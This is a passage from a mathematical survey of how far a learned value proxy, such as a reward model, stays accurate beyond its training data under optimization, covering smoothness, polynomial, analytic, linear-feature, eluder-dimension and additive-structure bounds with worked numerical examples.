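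Rainer proves a bound for classes that meet the condition. It is most useful when designers start by choosing the smallest error they would regard as serious. The theorem then gives a threshold, and if D stays below that threshold on T, it stays below the serious level everywhere in the region. As the chosen error gets smaller, the threshold shrinks more than proportionally. Rainer uses the functions xᵏ/k! to show that some such dependence is unavoidable. On [0, 1] none of their derivatives exceeds 1, yet each function's maximum over the whole interval is 2ᵏ times its maximum over the first half.

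### The cost of dimensions for very smooth functions

Bounding every derivative doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) reports a theorem of Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski about functions on the d-dimensional cube whose partial derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. Guaranteeing an error below 1 for all such functions takes at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ samples, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down.

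A counting argument shows why. When d = 100, we can group the coordinates into 50 pairs and add the two numbers in each pair, giving 50 sums that each run from 0 to 2. A function that is linear in each sum separately has 2⁵⁰ coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at one checked option imposes one linear equation on those coefficients, so with fewer than 2⁵⁰ checks, some nonzero function of this kind is zero at every checked option. We can rescale it so that its maximum is 1 and its values never fall below −1. A straight line that stays between −1 and 1 over an interval of length 2 has a slope of at most 1, so every derivative of the function is within the limit.

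If D is this function, U equals V at every checked option but exceeds V by 1 at an unchecked one. Ruling this out takes 2⁵⁰ checks, about 10¹⁵. That is far fewer than the 10⁷⁸ required under the Lipschitz condition, but still more than people could make.

The result depends on how one limits the derivatives, and *Weak and quasi-polynomial tractability of approximation of infinitely differentiable functions* (2013) compares several classes of functions with different limits. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* argues that functions in real problems often have more structure than smoothness, such as depending on only a few combinations of the coordinates. Smoothness alone does not imply this kind of structure.

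### Polynomials

If U and V are both polynomials of degree at most d, so is D. Its derivative of order d + 1 is then zero, so the remainder in Marbach's inequality disappears and the bound on D becomes proportional to ε. If |D| ≤ ε on [−1, 1], then |D(x)| ≤ ε·T_d(|x|) outside that interval, where T_d is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d, given by T_d(x) = cos(d arccos x) on [−1, 1]. This is the best possible bound, because D = ε·T_d satisfies the condition and reaches it. Outside the interval, T_d(|x|) grows roughly like ½(|x| + √(x² − 1))ᵈ.

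For ε = 0.001 this gives the following bounds:

| Degree | x = 1.1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.0035 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.0046 | 0.062 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 7.6 | 262 |

Agreement extends well past the data when the error is quadratic, but only about a tenth as far as one would like when the error has degree 10. Actual errors can reach these figures. If D = 0.001·T₁₀, the proxy is within 0.001 of V at every point from −1 to 1 but overrates the option at 1.5 by 7.6.

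The Remez inequality extends this to agreement on a scattered set, so it limits how high a thin spike can rise. *Norming Sets and Related Remez-type Inequalities* (Brudnyi and Yomdin, 2013) states that if |D| ≤ ε on a subset of [−1, 1] with total length m, then |D| is at most ε·T_d((4 − m)/m) on the whole interval. Suppose U passes a test with a disagreement rate of 1%, so that m = 1.98. For degree 10, the error on the remaining 1% is at most 3.8 times the tolerance, wherever that 1% lies. For degree 100, the factor is about 260 million, which is too large to rule out a tall spike.

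The result also weakens as the number of variables grows. In n dimensions, with agreement on a fraction λ of a convex region, the factor becomes T_d evaluated at (1 + (1 − λ)^(1/n))/(1 − (1 − λ)^(1/n)). For a quadratic D and a 1% disagreement rate, the factor is 1.08 in one dimension and about 3,800 in 100 dimensions. Brudnyi and Yomdin describe the inequality as sharp, so no smaller factor works for every convex region.

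Both results need a training region with some extent in every direction. Suppose the options have two features, length x₁ and informativeness x₂, which are equal throughout the training data. Then D = K(x₁ − x₂) is zero on the data for every K, and an optimizer that can produce long, uninformative text will find errors as large as K allows. This D is a polynomial of degree 1, so all its derivatives beyond the first are zero, and no limit on those derivatives excludes it. Yomdin proves more generally that when the data lie inside the zero set of some polynomial of degree s, limits on the derivatives of order s + 1 and above give no bound. Designers need either a limit on a lower derivative, such as a Lipschitz constant, or data in which length and informativeness differ.

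### Analytic functions

An analytic function is one that equals its own Taylor series near every point. Polynomials, the exponential and the sine are all analytic. B is not, because its Taylor series at x = 1 is zero while B is not. If two analytic functions agree exactly on a short interval, they agree everywhere.

Approximate agreement is another matter. Trefethen (2019) proves in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* that knowing an analytic function to within ε on an interval implies no bound whatever on its value at any point outside. The proof finds a polynomial that is smaller than ε on the interval and takes any value one likes at the chosen point. To get a bound, one has to assume that the function stays below some limit in a region of the complex plane around the interval. (An analytic function on the real line extends naturally to nearby complex numbers.)

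Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, work out the case that fits a value proxy best. Suppose people judge V at N + 1 equally spaced points from −1 to 1, each judgment is off by at most ε, and designers fit a polynomial U to the answers. V has to be analytic and at most Q in absolute value inside a Bernstein ellipse. This is an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, and its size parameter ρ is the sum of its two half-axes. It crosses the real line at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. For x between 1 and that edge, let r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ. With enough samples and a suitable degree for U,

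|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ C × Q/(1 − r) × (ε/Q)^α(x), where α(x) = −log r / log ρ.

The factor C depends on ρ and grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The important part is the exponent α(x). It equals 1 at the edge of the data, where the error is proportional to ε, and falls to 0 at the edge of the ellipse, where accuracy on the data no longer helps. With ρ = 4, Q = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the ellipse ends at x = 2.125:

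| x | α(x) | ε^α(x) | Reduction in ε needed to cut this by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.68 | 0.00008 | 30-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.015 | 1,900-fold |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10²⁰-fold |

At x = 1.5 the error is thus about 0.015 before constants, and the factor 1/(1 − r) raises it to 0.042, so agreement has dropped from six decimal places to one or two.

The exponent α(x) comes from choosing the degree M of the fitted polynomial to balance two errors at x. The first, about Q·rᴹ, comes from the part of V that the polynomial misses, and it shrinks as M grows. The second, about ε(ρr)ᴹ, comes from errors in the judgments, which a higher degree magnifies. The two are equal when M = log(Q/ε)/log ρ, or about 10 in the example, and each is then about Q(ε/Q)^α(x).

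No other way of fitting U does better in general. Demanet and Townsend prove this by summing high-degree Chebyshev polynomials T_n, each divided by ρⁿ, to get a function g that stays within ε of zero on [−1, 1] and grows outside it as fast as the bound permits. If the judgments are all zero, V could be either zero or g. Whatever value U takes at x, it is wrong by at least |g(x)|/2 in one of the two cases. The same limit applies to neural networks and polynomials, because the judgments are consistent with both cases.

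Extra data help only against some errors. In the example, once people have judged about 400 points, further judgments with the same error limit do not improve the bound. If the errors are independent random noise, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so adding labelers can reduce the effect of careless mistakes. But a bias that all the labelers share stays at ε however many of them there are, and extrapolation magnifies it.

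How quickly accuracy disappears depends on the shape of the region where the function is analytic and bounded. Trefethen compares a disk with a long strip. If a function is known to d digits on a disk of radius 1 and bounded on a disk of radius R, it is still known to d/2 digits at radius √R. In a strip that extends one unit to either side of the path away from the data, the number of correct digits falls by a factor of ten every 1.47 units. Having 3 digits left at a distance of 2π would require starting with 45,000.

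Extrapolation works better for functions that are analytic in the whole complex plane, but only up to a point. Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018) find in *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions* that, when such a function has a known limit on its growth, the exponent again declines from 1 to 0. Past the point where it reaches 0, in what they call a "forbidden" region, the samples contain essentially no information about the function.

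These are worst cases. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025), which reviews a method for fitting ratios of polynomials, remarks that extrapolating analytic functions often works surprisingly well in practice. But success at typical points is only weak evidence of success at the point an optimizer selects.

### Runge's phenomenon

Polynomial fitting can also fail inside the training region. Take V(x) = 1/(1 + 25x²), a smooth hump, and let U be the polynomial that matches V exactly at equally spaced points from −1 to 1. With 11 points, U is wrong by as much as 1.9 near the ends of the interval, and with 21 points by about 60. This is Runge's phenomenon, and adding more equally spaced points makes it worse.

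The extrapolation bounds assume that |D| ≤ ε throughout [−1, 1]. Runge's example violates this assumption, since D is zero at the checked points and large between them. Checking at points that crowd towards the ends of the interval solves this problem, as does fitting a polynomial of much lower degree than the number of points. Demanet and Townsend use a degree of at most ½√N. Interpolation through 21 equally spaced points can magnify errors in the judgments more than 650 times within the interval, compared with less than 3 times for 21 well-placed points. But no placement of points inside [−1, 1] removes the loss of accuracy beyond 1, because g would pass those checks too.

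### Values with thresholds

These bounds apply only if small changes to an option make small differences to how much humans value it. But many changes that matter are abrupt. A slightly higher dose can kill a patient, for example, and a slightly heavier load can make a bridge collapse.

Suppose x is the dose of a drug, scaled so that the tested doses run from −1 to 1. The benefit to a patient who survives is 0.5 + 0.2x. The chance of survival is S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(50(x − 1.2))), which is nearly 1 at low doses, one half at x = 1.2 and nearly 0 at doses slightly above that. Let V be the benefit times S, and let U be the benefit alone, as learned from tests in which almost everyone survived.

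On the tested doses, U differs from V by at most 0.00004. If doses up to 1.5 are feasible, the optimizer picks 1.5, where U = 0.8 and V is almost zero. The best dose is about 1.1, and picking 1.5 instead loses 0.72 in value.

V is analytic here, and all its derivatives are bounded, so the theorems apply, but their guarantees are very weak. The slope of D reaches about 9, so the Lipschitz bound at x = 1.5 is more than 4 on a scale where no value exceeds 0.8. S is infinite at complex numbers very close to x = 1.2, the dose that kills half the patients. No Bernstein ellipse on which V is bounded can therefore extend past 1.205, so the guarantee ends at about that dose.

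If the 50 in the formula were a 5, survival would already have dropped to 73% at the highest tested dose, and the tests would have revealed the danger. Smoothness helps to the extent that a threshold beyond the data also affects results within the training region, which a sharp threshold does not do.

There are two arguments that values are smoother than this. One is that physical quantities are the wrong coordinates. Value may change quite gradually with the number of people who survive, even if it changes abruptly with the dose. But a designer who uses survivors as a coordinate must then predict survivors from doses, and that prediction has the same threshold.

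The other argument uses probabilities. If every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, moving a probability of 0.01 from some outcomes to others changes expected value by at most 0.01, no matter how abruptly value varies among the outcomes. Expected value is therefore always Lipschitz in the amount of probability moved. But if a new plan mostly produces outcomes that the tested plans almost never produced, nearly all the probability has moved, and the bound allows an error of nearly 1. In the drug example, raising the dose from 1 to 1.5 moves almost every patient from one outcome to the other.

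## Capacity: function classes in which a few checks settle the rest

A limit on capacity can extend agreement to options that are nothing like the data, whereas a smoothness assumption extends it from one option to its neighbours. If V belongs to a small enough class of functions, its values at a few options determine its values at all the others. For example, eleven exact values determine a polynomial of degree 10 in one variable.

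### Average error and the chosen option

The usual bounds in statistical learning theory relate capacity and the amount of data to the average error on new cases from the training distribution. Suppose V is within ε of a linear function of d features, and designers fit U by least squares to n randomly drawn options. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) explain in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that the mean-square error on another random option is then of order d/n + ε². With enough data, the typical error is about ε, no matter how many features there are.

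An optimizer doesn't choose its option at random, so bounding the error at that option can take far more data than bounding the average error. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives an example in which one of n options is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. This class of functions is very simple by a standard measure of capacity, with a VC dimension of only 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of options on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. A learner who predicts 0 everywhere has an average error of 1/n, but finding the valuable option takes (n + 1)/2 checks on average, or about 500,000 for a million options.

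Trained networks show a milder version of this gap. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 random points of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

### Values that are nearly linear in known features

Lattimore and colleagues prove a bound that does cover the optimizer's point. Each option x has a list φ(x) of d known numbers, its features. For a summary these might include its length and the share of its statements that are invented. The assumption is that

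V(x) = θ·φ(x) + Δ(x), with |Δ(x)| ≤ ε at every feasible option,

where θ is an unknown list of weights and Δ is whatever the linear part misses. The features can include powers and products of other features, so polynomials of a fixed degree also qualify.

Designers can then select about 4d log log d + 16 options, ask people for the value of each, and fit a linear proxy U such that

|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε(1 + √(2d)) at every feasible option.

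By the basic inequality, the value loss is at most twice that. With ε = 0.01 and values between 0 and 1:

| Features | Checks | Largest possible error | Largest possible value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 627 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 7,700 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 89,000 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

With 100 features, about 630 checks give a useful guarantee, whether there are a thousand feasible options or a trillion. With 10,000 features, the guarantee only limits value loss to some number that is at least 1, which is no help because value loss can never exceed 1.

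Only a few options need checking, but deciding which ones is hard. The standard method looks at the features of every option, so it takes about kd² steps for k options, which is infeasible when the options are all possible texts. Lattimore and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Where the factor √(2d) comes from

The proof uses the theory of optimal experimental design, which studies where to take measurements so as to learn the most from them.

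1. Give each option x a weight ρ(x), with the weights summing to 1, and form the matrix G = Σ ρ(x)φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. G records how much the weighted options vary in each direction of feature space.
2. For any option y, let h(y) = φ(y)ᵀG⁻¹φ(y). This number is large if y lies far out in a direction that the weighted options hardly cover. The weighted average of h is always exactly d, so its maximum is at least d. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 states that the best weights bring the maximum down to d, using at most d(d + 1)/2 options. If we accept a maximum of 2d, then 4d log log d + 16 options are enough. These options are the core set.
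3. Ask people for V on the core set and fit the weights by least squares: θ̂ = G⁻¹Σ ρ(x)V(x)φ(x). The proxy is U(y) = θ̂·φ(y).
4. If V were exactly linear, θ̂ would equal θ. The deviations Δ shift U(y) by Σ ρ(x)Δ(x)φ(y)ᵀG⁻¹φ(x), which is at most ε times the weighted average of |φ(y)ᵀG⁻¹φ(x)|. An average never exceeds the root-mean-square, which here equals √h(y), so the shift is at most ε√(2d).
5. V itself can differ from its linear part by ε at y. Adding this gives |D(y)| ≤ ε(1 + √(2d)).

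With the best weights, the core set lies on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid centred at zero that contains all the feature vectors. Designers should therefore check extreme options, but ordinary training data consist mostly of typical ones.

Extra checks improve the bound on value loss only modestly. With d = 100 features, checking the full d(d + 1)/2 = 5,050 options reduces it from 0.30 to 0.22. *Sampling projections in the uniform norm* (2024) uses fewer checks, 2d points with equal weights, and its error is still of order ε√d but with a larger constant.

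Mistakes by the checkers matter more. If each judgment can be off by up to β, the error bound becomes ε + (ε + β)√(2d). With β = 0.01, the bound on value loss in the 100-feature example rises from 0.30 to 0.59.

An error bound of 0.15 also implies that the truly best option has a proxy value within 0.30 of the highest. If there aren't too many options in that range, people could judge them all directly. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses optimal design for a similar purpose. Its method finds every option within a chosen margin of the best. The paper tests the method on drug-discovery data and extends it to values that are only nearly linear.

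For long courses of action the guarantee is much weaker. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if features of states and actions approximate the long-run value of every policy to within ε, the loss is at most of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and they believe nobody can improve it.

### The cost of a smaller error

One might hope for a cleverer method whose loss stays close to ε. Lattimore and colleagues prove, building on an argument by Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang, that for some sets of features no such method is affordable. To guarantee a value loss below δ, any method then needs on average at least

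½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²))

checks on the hardest V. The proof hides one good option among a huge number of others. In d dimensions there is room for exponentially many vectors of length 1 that are nearly at right angles to one another, so that the product φ(x)·φ(y) of any two is at most ε/δ in absolute value. Let V equal δ at one option z and 0 at all the others. The linear function with weights δφ(z) equals δ at z and is at most ε in absolute value elsewhere, so V is within ε of a linear function wherever the good option happens to be. The features therefore give no clue to its location, and the only way to find it is to try the options one by one.

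With 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Value loss to stay below | Checks needed on average, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10¹³⁵ |
| 0.05 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 0.10 | 134,000 |
| 0.20 | 11 |

In both theorems, therefore, the achievable loss grows in proportion to ε√d, though the constants differ by a factor of ten or more. The lower bound is weak with only 100 features. It requires just 11 checks for a loss below 0.02, so a better method than the core set may exist at that size.

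Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain why ε√d matters. When ε√d is at least √(8 ln k), where k is the number of options, one can produce features that fit any such V to within ε without knowing anything about V. A close fit with thousands of features is therefore much weaker evidence that the features track what people value than a close fit with a few, which uninformative features could not achieve.

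Knowing that only a few features matter would help. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) assumes that just s of the d weights are nonzero, without specifying which. Its algorithm keeps a list of candidate proxies, each with its own choice of s features and weights. It looks for an option on which two candidates clearly disagree, checks that option, and discards at least one of the two candidates. This reduces the error to order ε, but the number of checks is of order (1/ε)ˢ times the number of ways to choose s features from d. For s = 3, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10¹¹ checks. Reaching an error of order sε takes only a number of checks polynomial in s/ε, but if the error must grow more slowly than s, the required number is again exponential in s.

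All these results assume that the linear part fits V to within ε at every feasible option. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) shows that a good fit at all options but one is not enough. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks an option and observes a noisy measurement of its value. On exactly linear problems, the best algorithms have a total loss over T rounds that grows roughly as d√T. If such a problem has about √T poor options, an algorithm can keep its loss that low only by trying at least one of them no more than a handful of times. Suppose that option's value is then raised until it is the best. The algorithm rarely tries it, so it behaves almost as before and keeps missing the best option, and its total loss grows in proportion to T.

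Ghosh and colleagues propose testing for linearity first, by using the values of d options to predict the value of another. The test can detect departures from linearity that affect most options, but would probably miss a single exceptional option. So the designers' claim that ε is small, like a claim about the Lipschitz constant of V, is about human values at options nobody has judged.

### Checks that miss a direction

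Training data for a reward model are not a core set. They usually consist of whatever outputs an earlier model produced, and some features may never vary among them. If none of the summaries people judged contains an invented statement, the data don't limit the reward model's error on a summary full of invented statements. Likewise, if length and informativeness always matched in the data, the data don't limit the error on long, uninformative text.

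For each linear function f of the features, one can divide the largest |f| over the feasible set by the largest |f| over the checked options. The highest such ratio, λ, measures how serious such gaps are. It is infinite if some linear function is zero at every check but nonzero at some other feasible option. Lattimore and colleagues use λ to show that the best possible error guarantee lies between ε(1 + λ) and ε(1 + 2λ).

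For the upper limit, let U be a linear function within ε of V at every check. The linear part of V is also within ε of V there, so it differs from U by at most 2ε on the checks and at most 2ελ anywhere. V differs from its linear part by at most ε, so U is within ε(1 + 2λ) of V everywhere. For the lower limit, let f be a linear function that is at most ε in absolute value on the checks and reaches ελ at some unchecked option y. Suppose people report a value of 0 at every check. V(y) could then be ε(1 + λ), with f as the linear part, or −ε(1 + λ), with −f as the linear part. Any choice of U(y) is wrong by at least ε(1 + λ) in one of these cases.

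For a core set, λ is at most √(2d), or about 14 for d = 100 features. Suppose instead that the share of invented statements ranges from 0 to 5% in the checked summaries and from 0 to 100% in the feasible ones. That feature alone makes λ at least 20. With ε = 0.01, no fitting method can then guarantee an error below 0.21, however many summaries in the 0 to 5% range people judge.

### Refitting after each choice

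Designers can also keep checking once optimization has begun. Each time the optimizer picks an option, they ask people for its true value and refit the proxy. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension to analyse this procedure. The name refers to an imaginary opponent who tries to keep presenting the learner with options whose values it can't yet predict.

For a class of functions and a scale τ, an option is τ-dependent on a list of earlier options if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the list sum to at most τ² also differ by at most τ at the option, so functions that nearly agree on the list must nearly agree on the option. An option that is not τ-dependent on the list is τ-independent of it. The eluder dimension E is the length of the longest sequence in which, for a single scale τ′ ≥ τ, every option is τ′-independent of the ones before it.

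Suppose V belongs to the class. After each check, the designers keep every function whose squared differences from the least-squares fit, added up over all the options checked so far, come to at most β. They set β high enough that noise in the judgments is unlikely to exclude V. Call a pick uncertain if two of the remaining functions differ by more than τ there. U and V both remain, so U can be wrong by more than τ only at an uncertain pick. The number of uncertain picks is at most

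(4β/τ² + 1) × E.

The proof counts groups of earlier uncertain picks in two ways:

1. At an uncertain pick, some two remaining functions differ by more than τ. If the pick depends on a group of earlier picks, those functions must have squared differences of more than τ² on that group. Their squared differences over all earlier picks total at most 4β, because each function is close to the least-squares fit. The pick therefore depends on fewer than 4β/τ² separate groups (or on none, if β = 0).
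2. Now sort m uncertain picks into groups one at a time, adding each to a group of which it is independent. No group can grow beyond E members. Some pick must therefore depend on at least m/E − 1 separate groups.
3. Together these give m/E − 1 ≤ 4β/τ², which is the bound.

If judgments are exact, β can be 0, and there are at most E uncertain picks. With β = 1 and τ = 0.5, there are at most 17E uncertain picks.

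This limits how many large surprises can occur, but not how bad each one is. If values run from 0 to C, Russo and Van Roy bound the total uncertainty over T picks by 1 + EC + 4√(EβT), with E measured at scale 1/T. The term EC allows for E picks at which the proxy is wrong by the full range of values. A surprise wastes one check when people can judge a plan before anyone carries it out, but if they can learn an option's value only by bringing it about, the first surprise could be a disaster that no refit can undo. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses a related coefficient to bound the sum of the squared uncertainties, so its bound also limits the total and not the single worst case.

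The count also covers only D(c), the error at the option picked. An optimizer that always picks the option with the highest U may settle on a mediocre one whose value it predicts perfectly and never try a better one that U underrates. The guarantees on value loss therefore apply to other rules, such as picking the option to which any remaining function assigns the highest value. Such a rule leads the optimizer to try options whose value is uncertain, which is a drawback if some of them could be catastrophic.

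If V is only within ε of a linear function, a sequential method still works, though the proved bounds are weaker than those for a core set. Van Roy and Dong's method always checks the option on which the remaining functions disagree most. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, their theorem guarantees a value loss of at most 0.76 after about 1,400 checks.

### Which classes have a small eluder dimension

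*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) collects the known results and adds several. In the table, each option's feature vector has length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most R.

| Class of functions | Eluder dimension at scale τ |
|---|---|
| Linear in d features | Of order d log(R/τ) |
| An increasing curve applied to a linear function, with slope between μ and L | At most of order d(L/μ)² log(RL/τ) |
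| Products of some of d inputs, each +1 or −1 | At most d |
| Thresholds on a scale of n steps | n |
| A single ReLU unit with d inputs | At least (R/4τ)^(d/2) |

The products are encouraging because they show that a class can have a small eluder dimension without being close to linear. Writing them as an increasing function of a linear function would take at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features.

A ReLU unit, the usual building block of neural networks, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. The input space contains exponentially many well-separated directions, and for each one, some setting of the unit gives a positive output in that direction and zero in all the others. Finding zero in any number of these directions therefore doesn't determine whether the output in the next is also zero. With 100 inputs and R = 2, the eluder dimension is at least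 70,000 at τ = 0.4 and at least 10⁵⁰ at τ = 0.05.

The star number counts cases of this kind. It is defined like the eluder dimension, except that each function must nearly agree with a reference function at all the other options in the list, not only the earlier ones. For thresholds, the star number is 2, while the eluder dimension is n. If doctors raise a dose step by step, each of 1,000 doses could be the first lethal one. If they can test doses in any order, they can find the threshold in about 10 tests by halving the range each time, though some of the tested doses may be lethal. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* proves that, for functions with only two values, the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the star number and the length of the longest threshold sequence are both finite.

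Reward models trained on comparisons usually apply a logistic curve to the difference between two scores to get the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. The curve is nearly flat for large differences, so a comparison that almost everyone decides the same way carries little information about how large the difference is. If differences run from −10 to 10, the factor (L/μ)² in the table is about 30 million.

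Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that a version of the eluder dimension must grow exponentially with the range of scores, but the constant in their exponent is so small that the growth becomes noticeable only for ranges in the thousands. They then define a localized eluder dimension, which leaves out sequences at large scales and so describes functions that already fit almost as well as the true one. For logistic models, this dimension is only of order d times a logarithm, which removes the exponential factor from the main term of their bound on total loss. The bound still includes a one-off term of order e^S, where S is the largest score. At S = 10, e^S is about 22,000, so the bound still allows a large loss before the fit gets close to the truth.

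The eluder dimension can also overstate how hard a class is. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its guarantees are sometimes too loose to reflect how much data a problem requires. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) gives an example from preference learning. In its model, a low-rank d-by-d matrix determines which of two answers people prefer. The number of parameters needed to describe such a matrix is proportional to d, but the eluder dimension grows as d² because the class contains a separate spike for every pair of coordinates.

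For whole neural networks, Berner and colleagues prove a lower bound that doesn't involve the eluder dimension. Suppose V could be any ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d and coefficients of at most c in absolute value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 everywhere takes at least

2ᵈ × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

checks, even if the answers are exact and the learner chooses each check in the light of earlier answers. For 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2, this comes to about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A small average error over the same class takes only a polynomial number of checks in d. The lower bound applies to the hardest V that such a network can represent. If designers know that V has further structure, and build this into how they fit U, far fewer checks may be enough.

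## Additive values: agreement on parts and agreement on new combinations

Additivity is one structure that sharply reduces the number of checks needed. A function is additive if it is a sum of terms, each depending on one factor of the option, such as the length of a summary or its tone. The terms can have any shape, including jumps. If D is additive, checks that change one factor at a time limit the error at combinations that nobody has judged.

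Designers can make U additive by scoring each factor separately and adding the scores. But any interaction between factors in V that U omits becomes part of D.

### From single changes to combinations

Describe an option by d factors, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and suppose that

D(x) = D₁(x₁) + … + D_d(x_d).

Pick a reference option r. Let r[i] be the option that takes its i-th factor from x and all its other factors from r. Going from r to r[i] changes only the i-th term of D. Adding up these changes for all d factors gives

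D(x) = D(r) + [D(r[1]) − D(r)] + … + [D(r[d]) − D(r)]

= D(r[1]) + … + D(r[d]) − (d − 1)D(r).

If |D| is at most ε at the reference and at each option r[i], then |D(x)| is at most dε + (d − 1)ε = (2d − 1)ε.

With two factors the bound is 3ε, and the following invented numbers reach it.

| Summary | Judged? | V | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain (reference) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
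| Long and plain | Yes | 0.62 | 0.63 | +0.01 |
| Short and playful | Yes | 0.55 | 0.56 | +0.01 |
| Long and playful | No | 0.67 | 0.70 | +0.03 |

The value loss is at most 2dε, which is less than twice the bound on the error. The term −(d − 1)D(r) is the same for every option, so it cancels when we subtract D(b) from D(c), and each factor on which b and c differ contributes at most 2ε to the difference.

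Suppose there are 100 factors with six levels each. Changing one factor at a time takes 501 checks, which cover all 6¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁸) combinations. But the error can be up to 199ε, so ε has to be very small. Designers who can choose any combinations to check would do better with the core set of Lattimore and colleagues. Because an additive function of these factors is linear in 501 features, a core set of about 3,700 combinations reduces the largest possible error to about 32ε.

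The errors are also unlikely to cancel. If every combination is feasible, an optimizer of an additive proxy picks the highest-scoring level of each factor separately. The optimizer's curse then applies to each factor, so the errors at the chosen combination c tend to be positive and add up.

If D differs from an additive function by at most κ at every feasible option, the error bound becomes (2d − 1)ε + 2dκ. With ten factors and ε = κ = 0.01, this is 0.39. The bound covers only new combinations of levels that people have already judged. If no judged summary is longer than a page, the bound does not limit the error for a ten-page summary.

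### Which combinations the data determine

Ordinary training data rarely change one factor at a time. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) work out when data on some combinations determine an additive function's value at a new one. They write each option as a list of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each factor level the option has. If the list for a new combination is a weighted sum of the lists for judged options, with weights that sum to one, then its value is the same weighted sum of their values. The error at the new combination is therefore at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

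For two factors, we can draw a grid with a row for each level of one factor and a column for each level of the other. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 cells, and 19 judged cells can determine the rest. If these are the first row and first column, the error in any other cell is at most 3ε. If they form a staircase along the diagonal, calculating the value in the corner farthest from the staircase uses all 19, and the error there can be 19ε.

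When the judged cells split into groups that share no row or column, the data don't determine the score of any combination that mixes the groups. Suppose people have judged playful answers only to casual questions and formal answers only to medical ones. Adding any number K to the score for a playful tone and subtracting K from the score for a casual question changes no score in the training data, but it raises the score of a playful answer to a medical question by K.

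A fairly small random sample usually avoids such splits. In the example with 100 factors, a theorem of Mahajan and colleagues implies that exact judgments of about 25,000 randomly chosen combinations have at least a 95% chance of determining all 10⁷⁸.

Networks trained in the usual way may not use additive structure even when it would help. Mahajan and colleagues trained classifiers on photos of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, leaving out one of the four combinations of bird and background. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination was 62% when all four were present and 43% when one was missing, averaged over which one was left out. A classifier built from a separate term for each attribute got 79% with one combination missing.

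### Dong and Ma's theorems

These bounds assume a small error at every judged option. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, start from a small mean-square error under a training distribution P and ask when this guarantees a small one under another distribution Q. For a class of functions, they define τ as the largest possible value of

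E_Q[(f − g)²] / E_P[(f − g)²],

where f and g are any two functions in the class. If U and V both belong to the class, the mean-square error under Q is at most τ times the error under P. If some function in the class comes within a mean-square error of η of V, averaged over P and Q, the error under Q is at most 4τ times the error under P, plus (8τ + 4)η.

For the class of all bounded functions, τ is the largest density ratio between Q and P, which is infinite if Q includes options that P never produces. For additive functions it can be finite. With two factors that each take finitely many levels, Dong and Ma prove that

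τ ≤ (2/λ₂) × the largest ratio Q(level)/P(level) for any level of either factor.

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from P (the normalized signless Laplacian of the grid). It measures how well connected the training data are and is zero if they split into separate groups. Suppose P is uniform on the first three summaries in the table above, and Q always produces the fourth. Then λ₂ = 1/2 and the largest ratio is 3, so τ is at most 12. The exact value of τ is 9, so the typical error can triple, which matches the bound of 3ε.

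The theorems for continuous factors assume that the factors are normally distributed. Each factor must have the same distribution under Q as under P, though the correlations between factors may change. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix under P must also be above zero, so that no factor is an exact linear function of the others. Under these conditions, any two additive functions that nearly agree on P also nearly agree on Q. One theorem covers sums of functions of single coordinates, and another covers sums of two arbitrary functions, each applied to a separate group of coordinates.

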